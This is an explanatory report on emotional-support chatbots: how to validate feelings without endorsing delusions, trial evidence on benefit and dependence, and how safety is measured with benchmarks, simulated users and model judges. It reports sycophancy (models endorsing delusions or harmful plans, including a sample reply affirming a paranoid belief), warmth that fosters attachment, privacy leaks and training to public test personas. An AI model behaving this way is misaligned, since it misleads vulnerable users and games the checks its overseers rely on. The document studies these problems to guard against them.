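An assistant that challenged every doubtful statement would be a poor listener, and many therapists would object to calling validation a fault, as SIM-VAIL's first reviewer pointed out. Therapy for psychosis depends on validating emotions and helping people see some of their experiences as normal, and it doesn't usually argue with beliefs. Playing down a symptom can also be right, because some people who have recovered from psychosis watch so anxiously for signs of relapse that the anxiety itself raises their risk.

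The researchers agreed that validation and reassurance are not harmful in themselves. They become harmful when they endorse a distorted belief, discourage someone from seeking help, or encourage dependence or repeated reassurance-seeking. An assistant therefore has to distinguish the user's feelings from their beliefs.

Garcia and colleagues describe four ways a psychiatrist might respond to a delusion. The replies below apply them to a user who thinks the driver of a parked van is monitoring him.

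| Approach | Possible reply | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the feeling | "That sounds frightening, and exhausting if it's been going on for weeks." | Trust is fragile or the person is very distressed |
| Gently test the belief | "What else might explain the van being there?" | The person trusts the listener or wants help working out what is real |
| Redirect | "Shall we think about how to get through tonight?" | Discussing the belief would not help |
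| Go along with it | "You're right to trust your instincts about him." | Generally harmful |

An assistant is safest starting by acknowledging the feeling, because it cannot see the person and rarely knows how much they trust it. If someone fears that a driver is spying on them, the fear is real whether or not the belief is true, so acknowledging it is appropriate either way. The wording matters because "you're right to be frightened" implies that the threat is real, whereas "I can see why that would frighten you" accepts only the emotion.

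The same approach works for the man with the business plan. The assistant could say that the idea obviously excites him, then point out that ten hours is very little sleep for a week and that his sister has noticed a change. It could suggest that he wait to resign until he has slept and spoken to a doctor. This takes his excitement seriously without calling the plan brilliant or telling him he is manic.

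Sympathy can sound like agreement if the assistant offers nothing else. A user who is frightened of being watched may eventually ask, "Do you believe me?" The assistant should answer honestly, perhaps by saying, "I believe that you're scared. I can't tell from here whether anyone is watching you. Is there someone you trust who could come over and talk this through with you?"

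## Do these assistants help, and what do they displace?

The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a clinical chatbot whose developers monitored its conversations. Trials of general chatbots, which far more people use, have found little or no lasting benefit. This difference matters for safety because people can reasonably accept more risk from a product that relieves depression than from one that is only pleasant to talk to.

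### The main trials

A randomised trial assigns the assistant by chance, so the groups should differ only in what they received. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) tested Therabot, the only supervised clinical tool among the six products and models below.

Three trials tested general-purpose models. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) studied what happens after people ask GPT-4o for advice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), by a team from MIT and OpenAI, looked at loneliness and dependence among ChatGPT users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) examined attachment to warmer and cooler versions of Llama 3.1.

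Two more trials tested automated apps. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave students a wellbeing app called Flourish. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT.

| Trial | What people used | Participants | Comparison | Length | Main result |
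|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | 4 weeks, plus 4 of follow-up | Larger falls in symptoms in all three groups |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, one 20-minute talk about a personal problem | 2,302 UK adults | A talk with GPT-4o about hobbies | Follow-up after 2 to 3 weeks | No lasting difference in wellbeing |
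| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), by text or voice | 981 adults | Other versions and topics | 4 weeks | Very small differences in loneliness and dependence |
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, warmer or cooler | 2,028 UK adults | Other versions and topics | 4 weeks | More attachment to warmer versions, no gain in health |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish | 486 US students | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Better mood (d = 0.33), no significant change in depression or anxiety |
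| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind or ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 147 adults | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | Less depression on one scale (d = 0.47 and 0.44) |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a *d* of 0.44, about two-thirds of the ChatGPT users would have done better than the average person in the comparison group.

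### Therabot and its supervisors

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks of using Therabot, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression and 31% in people with generalised anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in a third group, whose members were at high risk of an eating disorder but, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, did not have an established one. These percentages include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Its effect is measured by comparing its users with people on a waiting list, and the difference was statistically significant for all three groups.

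People used Therabot for about six hours on average, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people with access to the chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*.

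The result therefore applies to Therabot as it was used in the trial. The developers had trained it on dialogues between therapists and patients, selected people with particular conditions, prompted them every day and kept staff ready to step in. ChatGPT has none of these features, and the trial cannot show how much of the benefit would remain without them. Jacobson said the trial does not validate commercial therapy apps, most of which do not appear to train their models on evidence-based practice.

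### General chatbots

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether advice about a personal problem helps people more than ordinary conversation does. Participants chose to discuss health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o (May 2024 version), while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Eight versions of GPT-4o's instructions varied how much it emphasised safety, how practical its advice was, and whether it had personal information about the user.

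Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. But their wellbeing was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the conversation, and by follow-up the difference had gone. Giving the model personal information improved wellbeing slightly compared with generic advice, but not beyond the hobby group's level.

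Participants who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it. However, the same was true of people who followed tips about their hobbies, so the gain may simply reflect readiness to change.

This is good evidence against a lasting benefit from one conversation in the general population. It is weaker evidence about people in distress or those who return every night. The researchers also screened every reply with a separate model and replaced harmful ones, a protection that ordinary users of GPT-4o did not have. People often followed the chatbot's advice, including 62% of those with the most severe problems, which is a reason for concern even without an average effect on wellbeing.

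The trial by Kuta and colleagues is more favourable to general chatbots. In the trial, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, ChatGPT reduced scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire about as much as ChatMind did. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale. The researchers designed this pilot to detect only very large effects, so it cannot establish that the two products work equally well. In the ChatMind group, 39% of participants completed every session, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group.

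### Wellbeing apps

Flourish is closer than Therabot to a non-diagnostic assistant. Its chatbot asks students how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. In autumn 2024, students with the app reported better mood, more resilience and a stronger sense of belonging than those on the waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster in the app group.

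The gains were small, and most only just reached statistical significance in a trial that measured about 15 outcomes, so one or two may be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another owns shares in it. The trial found no effect on depression or anxiety, which is not surprising, since the students had not been selected for either.

Other results are mixed. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) appears to describe the same trial. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found that one session with a chatbot designed to challenge people's beliefs about a breakup reduced distress a week later, compared with answering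 questionnaires alone. *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (Zijtregtop) describes evidence from Mexico that an app can produce a sustained improvement.

A short exercise may work better for a narrow problem, such as a breakup, than for the many difficulties of a first year with a baby. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of generative AI trials. The review found that depressive symptoms fell modestly, but that the trials were too weak to show whether the technology itself was responsible.

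### Why waiting lists flatter an assistant

Comparing an assistant with a waiting list usually makes the assistant look more effective than it is. The comparison does account for people who would have recovered anyway, so it is better than no comparison. But people with the app know they are getting something new, may expect it to work, and receive regular reminders that someone is interested in how they feel. People on the waiting list know they are missing out, and some may put off other steps because they expect help later.

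All of this can widen the gap between the groups even if the assistant's advice is useless. Self-reported symptoms make the problem worse, because participants who like the app may report milder symptoms than they have. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such effects for Flourish. The FDA's advisory committee doubted the value of waiting-list control groups for the same kind of product.

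A better comparison gives everyone something plausible to use. Luettgau and colleagues' trial did this with conversations about hobbies, and the apparent benefit of discussing a problem disappeared. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* went further by comparing a generative version of Woebot with the scripted one in 160 adults for two weeks in October 2023. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version, so any difference in outcome could be attributed to the generative part. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to review the comparisons such trials use.

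It is uncertain how much comparisons with waiting lists exaggerate the benefits of chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found no significant advantage for chatbots over usual care in two studies, as critics of waiting lists would expect. But it found a larger advantage over self-help books in five studies (*d* = 0.53) than over waiting lists in three (*d* = 0.19). With so few studies, differences between the products and participants could easily explain this.

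A chatbot may also help no more than a waiting list alone. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of Wysa among people awaiting talking therapy from the National Health Service in London. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points over 12 weeks with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people took part and 30 dropped out, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

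### Why satisfaction is not improvement

Users' opinions of an assistant are a poor guide to whether it improves their mental health. A person may enjoy a conversation, feel better for an hour and be just as depressed a month later. In Cachia and colleagues' trial, 58% of users spontaneously wrote that Flourish had improved their wellbeing, although their depression and anxiety had not changed significantly. Kahlon and colleagues cite the survey of young Americans in which 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice found the advice somewhat or very helpful. They note that flattering replies may partly explain this.

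Short-term mood can be equally misleading. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt happier in the moment after three five-minute chats about emotional topics than after writing about the same topics alone. Kirk and colleagues also measured mood before and after each conversation. They found that warmer versions of the model improved people's mood, but this improvement shrank over the month and had no detectable effect on their wellbeing.

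People can prefer an assistant that serves them worse. Stanford University (2026) describes experiments in which users preferred agreeable chatbots, even though these chatbots left them less empathetic and more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict.

### Loneliness and dependence

The often-repeated finding that chatbots make people lonely comes mostly from correlations. Fang and colleagues' trial produced both randomised comparisons and correlations, which news reports can easily confuse.

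The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. After controlling for time spent, people using either voice ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people using text, on a scale from 1 to 4. Those assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those with a free choice, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People would hardly notice differences this small in their lives.

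Even these figures depend on a statistical adjustment for time spent talking to the assistant. People assigned the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day and those assigned text for 4.4, so time spent was partly a result of the assignment, and adjusting for it can distort the comparison. In their scoping review of harms, Diel and colleagues report that the trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

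The clearer pattern was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot, and seeing less of other people. This correlation held after the researchers accounted for how lonely or dependent participants had been at the start. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less, without either causing the other.

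Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Since everyone had a chatbot, neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as possible explanations.

Other studies suggest that distress often comes before dependence on chatbots. Diel and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues that followed 3,843 adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. If this pattern is general, heavy use is a useful sign that someone may be struggling, and cutting off their access would not by itself make them well.

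#### What a warmer assistant does

Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence that an assistant's design can cause attachment. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, simulating emotions or expressing interest in the user. People talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

Warmer versions made people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Warmth had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection.

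In 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment declined, which the researchers consider an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cool one, or for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. The pattern comes from ratings over four weeks and does not mean that these people were addicted.

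Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, since people disliked the most effusive ones. The typical model released in 2025 was already between neutral and moderately warm on the same scale. A company that tuned its assistant for popularity could therefore increase attachment without intending to.

The researchers also randomly assigned conversation topics. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters relied on the assistant more than those who had debated UK policy, and their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a non-randomised comparison, they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, so the emotional conversations probably did little good rather than harm.

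None of these trials shows that moderate use of an assistant reduces contact with other people, but none ran for longer than six weeks, and few participants used a chatbot for hours a day. The results for Flourish suggest that an assistant that directs users towards other people may increase that contact, though the trial used a waiting-list control group and involved company researchers.

### Do people put off professional care?

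The trials measured symptoms and mood, and the evidence on help-seeking comes mainly from surveys and interviews. It points both ways.

In the survey of young Americans, those who asked a chatbot about their mental health were more likely than others to have recently discussed it with a physician. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed 354 people who used AI for emotional support. Of these, 61% had received mental-health care at some point, and 18.6% were receiving it at the time. Kahlon and colleagues cite the American Psychological Association's survey, in which 30% of psychologists had patients who used AI to diagnose themselves before seeking help.

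These figures are compatible with assistants encouraging people to get care, but they don't establish it, because people with worse symptoms are more likely both to see a doctor and to ask a chatbot. Psychologists also meet only the patients who eventually sought care, so they miss anyone who didn't because a chatbot reassured them.

Some people Kahlon and colleagues describe use a language model as a complete substitute for therapy. One could not afford or find a therapist, so the assistant displaced no care. Another had tried a psychologist and found the answers inadequate, which is more worrying because professional care was available. After Ash's withdrawal from the United Kingdom, about a quarter of the former users surveyed went mostly without support, which also suggests that assistants often fill a gap in care.

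Probably some people use assistants alongside professional care, some use them instead of it, and an unknown number delay care because of them. Researchers could measure these effects by randomly giving people an assistant that recommends seeing a doctor when problems persist, then recording appointments as well as symptoms. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed the model's advice, which gives some reason for optimism, although booking a therapist takes more effort and money than following most suggestions.

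### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Diel and colleagues' scoping review covers 119 articles on how language-model chatbots might damage mental health. It is most useful for separating harms researchers have observed in people from those they have inferred or seen only in a model's replies.

| Possible harm | Main evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker thinking or memory after handing mental work to a chatbot | Three experiments, with surveys and interviews | A short-term causal effect is likely, long-term effects are unknown |
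| Emotional dependence and withdrawal | Mostly correlations, 19 of 36 articles | Dependence goes with loneliness and depression, but the cause is unclear |
| Unsafe or biased replies about mental health | Mostly tests on written cases, 18 of 29 articles | Models can give such replies, but how they affect users is unknown |
| Delusions strengthened by a chatbot | Six conceptual articles and one test with simulated users | Models can endorse delusions, but the effect on patients is unknown |
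| Damage to a patient's relationship with a therapist | Argument in one article | The harm is plausible, but its frequency is unknown |

The best-supported harm is to cognitive performance, which has little to do with emotional support. Evidence for the most serious harms comes largely from individual cases. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 review in *Psychiatric Services* that collected 26 apparent cases of psychosis and two of depression and suicide during heavy chatbot use. These cases justify precautions but cannot show how common such harms are.

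No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions, so weak evidence of harm does not mean that assistants are safe. The review deliberately left out benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies it included, so it cannot show whether harms outweigh benefits.

### The case for access

The argument for these assistants is strongest where people would otherwise get no help. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive even minimally adequate treatment. According to Jacobson, the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. No plausible increase in the number of therapists would close that gap soon.

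Shame keeps other people from seeking help. Cachia and colleagues cite a survey of US students in which 7% said they would think less of someone for seeking help, but 41% believed that others would. An assistant lets a student who fears this judgment talk without anyone finding out. It is also available at night, when Therabot's users sometimes wrote the most.

A waiting list is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise have no treatment, and almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. Some of their improvement may have come from attention or hope, but they still felt better. The meta-analysis of therapy chatbots also found that chatbots helped more than self-help books, the other cheap option for someone on their own.

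The argument supports tested tools more than whatever chatbot is available. A person without a clinician also has nobody to notice a bad reply, and general models have not yet been shown to produce more than a brief lift in mood. But supervision like Therabot's is expensive. Jacobson monitored all of the roughly 26,000 messages its users sent, and staff needed to act only 28 times. A service for people without clinicians would have to find such rare cases without an expert reading every message.

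## How is reliability measured, before and after release?

An assistant is reliable if it behaves acceptably every time, including when someone repeats a conversation, rewords a message or writes in another language, when a different kind of person uses it, and when the conversation runs to hundreds of messages. Average quality is not enough to show this, because a high average can include a very bad reply to someone who may be suicidal. For example, an assistant that scores 9 out of 10 on every reply to people in distress has the same average as one that scores 10 nine times and then 0.

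*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated runs, and robustness means coping with rewording and faults. Predictability means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety is how often failures break the rules and how severe they are. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the rest of the time. They tested 15 models on tasks other than emotional support and found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability over two years of releases.

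Emotional-support chatbots show the same problem. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a test built for Mexican Spanish and US English, compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in June 2026. Their overall scores were within 0.74 points of one another on a ten-point scale, but their scores on individual measures differed by up to six points. When the test was run five times, even the most consistent model's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10. Some of this variation may have arisen because another model improvised the user's side of each conversation. Still, a developer who ran the test only once could have got a very low or very high score on that measure.

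Automatically translating an English test would not reliably produce the idioms people use to express distress in another language, or the right local crisis line. For example, a Mexican user might write "ya no le veo sentido" ("I don't see the point any more"), and a good hand-over would name a Mexican crisis line.

### Two calculations

A low failure rate per reply can mean a high failure rate per conversation. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of failing, a conversation with 30 replies has a 26% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰). With 100 replies, that chance rises to 63%.

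Failures cluster within conversations. Each reply builds on the conversation so far, so one bad reply makes another more likely, as the SIM-VAIL audit found. Some users are also harder to help than others. If 1,000 people each have a 30-turn conversation and 1% of the replies are bad, there are 300 bad replies. About 260 people receive at least one if the bad replies are scattered at random, but if they come in runs of ten, 30 people receive ten each. The failure rate per reply is the same in both cases, so developers also need to count failures per conversation.

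The failure rate can also rise as a conversation gets longer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies about suicide and self-harm as the conversation grew, while the October version was steadier. A failure rate measured over five turns may therefore greatly underestimate the rate at turn 200.

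A perfect result on 300 test conversations shows, with 95% confidence, only that an assistant's true failure rate is below about 1%. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.99% would still get through all 300 without a failure about one time in 20. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of conversations.

| Test conversations, all without failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
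|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For a service with a million conversations a week, a failure rate of 0.99% would mean 9,900 failures a week. This estimate holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Running ten simulated users 30 times each produces 300 conversations, but these provide little evidence of how the assistant would respond to anyone unlike those ten.

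### A test with simulated users, step by step

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) tests how assistants respond to people who may be suicidal. Researchers at Spring Health, a US mental-health company, developed it with clinicians and made the code public. Belli and colleagues describe the May 2026 version, which works in five steps.

The test uses 100 personas, which are written descriptions of users. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk, and 10 at no risk, as a control group. The personas also vary in age, gender, money worries, isolation, recent troubles and how openly the person talks about suicidal thoughts. Language models drafted the life stories and typical phrases, and clinicians checked them.

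A language model plays each persona in two conversations with the assistant, each up to 30 turns long. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the assistant profusely. The developers now instruct the model to write as the persona would and to leave if the conversation stops being useful, and many simulated users do leave in apparent frustration.

**Rubric.** Clinicians wrote the criteria, which cover five dimensions.

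| Dimension | What the assistant should do | Example of a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Notice statements that may indicate suicidal thoughts | Carrying on as if the user had said nothing unusual |
| Confirms risk | Ask directly about safety or suicidal thoughts | Never asking |
| Guides to human care | Offer specific crisis resources and encourage contact with people | Giving no crisis resource when the user needs one |
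| Supportive conversation | Validate feelings without reinforcing suicidal thinking | Blaming or shaming the user |
| Follows AI boundaries | Remind the user of its limits | Diagnosing the user, or encouraging reliance on AI instead of people |

**Model judge.** A second language model reads the finished conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions on each dimension start with the most serious failures. When the judge finds a failure, it records the rating and moves to the next dimension. If a simulated user says that she feels like a burden, and the assistant sympathises but never asks what she means, the judge would rate the conversation as having high potential for harm on the "confirms risk" dimension. The developer could then see which question the assistant failed.

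For each dimension, the test reports the percentage of conversations that the judge gave each rating (best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful), excluding those where the dimension did not apply. If a dimension applied in 180 conversations and the judge rated 45 of them potentially very harmful, the test would report 25% for that rating. The test gives no overall score, which makes models harder to compare but prevents a warm manner from offsetting a failure to provide a crisis line number.

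VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, only in English and mainly for a US population. It evaluates only the text of replies, not pop-ups, memory from earlier sessions or any human team that might step in. The personas are also public, so a company could train its model to do well with them.

### Do clinicians agree with VERA-MH?

The model judge agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports a validation of an earlier version of the test, which had only ten personas. The simulated users held 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of six licensed clinicians and all four model judges rated each conversation.

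The clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of a possible 1. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81, and the other three judges' ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. A majority rating is less affected by individual quirks and so is easier to match, which means the 0.81 does not show that GPT-4o was a better judge than a clinician. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater in the group, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

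The judges were worse at finding the most harmful replies. Clinicians, by majority rating, put 106 items in the most harmful category, and the judges caught 82 to 90 of them (77% to 85%). A developer whose reviewers checked only the conversations that the judge marked as failing would miss the rest.

Narrow questions seem to have greatly improved the judge's agreement with clinicians. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that an early judge, given the whole rubric at once, matched individual clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the dimension, and tended to be more lenient. In the later validation, which used narrow questions, 83% of the judge's ratings matched. The conversations, the judge and the rating categories had also changed, so the question format may not explain all of the improvement.

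The clinicians were less convinced by the simulated users. On average, they rated the users' portrayal of people with mental-health problems 3.4 out of 5 for realism, and their communication 2.9. Some clinicians said the simulated users repeated themselves, a problem the developers have since worked on. The simulated users also often disclosed more or less than instructed. Clinicians' ratings of disclosure matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, though most mismatches were by one step. This weakens the test for people who say little, where it matters most because assistants are most likely to miss them.

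All the researchers worked for Spring Health and owned shares in it. All the clinicians also worked there, had trained together, and had received feedback between rounds, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

Newer methods may produce more convincing simulated users. *SimAI* (2026) describes a system that builds each simulated person from a network of linked thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations. Different parts of the network become active as the conversation progresses. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and found them more authentic than those from comparison systems.

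A simulated user must also keep the same persona throughout a test. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) describes one check, in which the simulated patient has a neutral conversation and completes a symptom questionnaire after three, six and nine exchanges. Three other models also complete the questionnaire on the patient's behalf, using only the transcript. If the answers differ over time and nothing in the conversation explains the change, the same inconsistency could affect an assistant's test score.

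### TrustMH-Bench's eight dimensions

TrustMH-Bench covers many dangers, but less closely than VERA-MH, which examines only one. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (March 2026) used TrustMH-Bench to test six general models and six specialised for mental health. GPT-4.1 judged most of the written replies.

| Dimension | What it measures | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Knowledge of mental health and skill in using it | MentalLLaMA answered 24.7% of knowledge questions correctly |
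| Crisis identification and escalation | Recognising emergencies and responding to them | Most models often labelled violent thoughts as no crisis |
| Safety | Resisting prompts designed to produce harmful replies | SoulChat2 and Simpsybot refused only about 70% |
| Fairness | Equal quality for different groups of people | Quality varied seven to eight times as much for Meditron3-70B and PsycoLLM as for GPT-5.1 |
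| Privacy | Keeping sensitive information confidential | General models typically leaked it in over half of the replies tested |
| Robustness | Coping with typing errors and other noise | Claude Sonnet 4.5's average reply score fell from 4.59 to 1.92 |
| Anti-sycophancy | Not endorsing harmful plans or biased opinions | GPT-4o mini rejected 36% of problematic plans |
| Ethics | Following professional codes in dilemmas | Most models chose the preferred answer 60% to 75% of the time |

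Xiong and colleagues mostly use "reliability" to mean competence. A model can pass a psychiatry exam and still respond inconsistently to the same distressed message, well one day and badly the next. Their robustness and fairness tests come closer to measuring reliability in the engineering sense, because they check whether response quality holds when the wording or the person changes.

The benchmark cannot measure consistency between runs. The researchers set every model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0. This makes results easier to reproduce but removes much of the variation that users experience. Some variation may remain, since Chacón Sartori found that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced a different conversation on every run even at temperature 0.

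No model did well on all eight dimensions, and specialised models were often worse than general ones at recognising crises. An average across the eight would be of little use, because good exam results do not make up for disclosing a user's private information. A developer could use the benchmark to find weak areas and then test them in longer conversations.

### When can a model judge replace a person?

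Model judges are dependable when the question is specific and the answer is visible in the text, but much less so when they rate warmth or overall safety.

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared four language-model judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with three human experts who had psychiatric training. Both groups rated replies to 1,000 messages, each of which had one reply from a person and nine from models. They rated four qualities of cognitive support (guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety) and three of affective support (empathy, helpfulness and understanding). The researchers excluded judges' ratings of their own replies, since models tend to favour their own work.

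| Quality | Agreement on which models were better | How the judges' scores compared with the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.77 points higher |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | From 0.14 lower to 0.46 higher |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.82 points higher |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.05 to 0.43 points higher |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.25 points higher |

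On this evidence, a developer could use a judge to decide which of two models gives more informative replies. The judges also ranked models' empathy much as the experts did, though with wide margins of error. However, the empathy scores they gave were too high by more than half a point out of five, so a company that promised a score of at least 4.5 could meet its target by choosing a judge that tends to give high scores.

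The poor result for safety is harder to interpret because the experts gave all nine models average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, which left the judges little difference to detect. When scores vary this little, agreement tends to look low even if the judges would recognise a dangerous reply. The study also used only single replies in English.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) supports this more favourable reading. Its three judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed well with people on safety scores for replies to users with delusions or in distress (0.74 to 0.86), but much less on empathy scores (0.17 to 0.57). VERA-MH's judges also did well on safety when they answered narrow questions about conversations that contained real failures.

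Judges tend to score chatbots more generously when asked broad questions. Chacón Sartori had the same judge score 57 conversations twice, first on a general scale from 1 to 10 and then by checking five specific behaviours for each measure, such as whether the chatbot had asked a safety question. The general scale substantially inflated scores on 10 of the 19 measures. However, nobody compared either set of scores with clinicians' ratings.

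Using several judges does not solve the problem if they share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges and two clinicians rated 50 replies to medical questions that lacked important facts. Every model judge accepted more of the replies than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. *aipsy-judge* (2026) warns about the opposite case, in which one judge differs from the others on the rare, serious replies and averaging hides the difference.

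*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, concludes that model judges should complement experts rather than replace them. Judges can check thousands of an assistant's conversations for a missing crisis number or an unwanted diagnosis. People should first validate each question the judge will answer, then keep reading a random sample of conversations, including ones the judge passed. Clinicians still need to decide whether an ambiguous reply was acceptable.

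### What clinicians' disagreement does to a target score

Checking judges against clinicians works only if the clinicians agree, and often they do not. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2 on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. Although the psychiatrists had practised together for 90 minutes, their agreement on the researchers' main measure ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. They disagreed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD.

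The psychiatrists disagreed most consistently about whether a reply made the limits of AI clear enough. One wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

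Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives 3, a score that neither psychiatrist thought the reply deserved. If a company required an average of at least 3.5 for clear limits, the same replies would pass if it had hired the psychiatrist whose ratings averaged 3.8 and fail if it had hired the one whose ratings averaged 2.1. A larger panel would give a steadier average, but the result would still depend on how many members held each view. Training a model on the average could be worse, because it would teach the model a compromise that no clinician had recommended.

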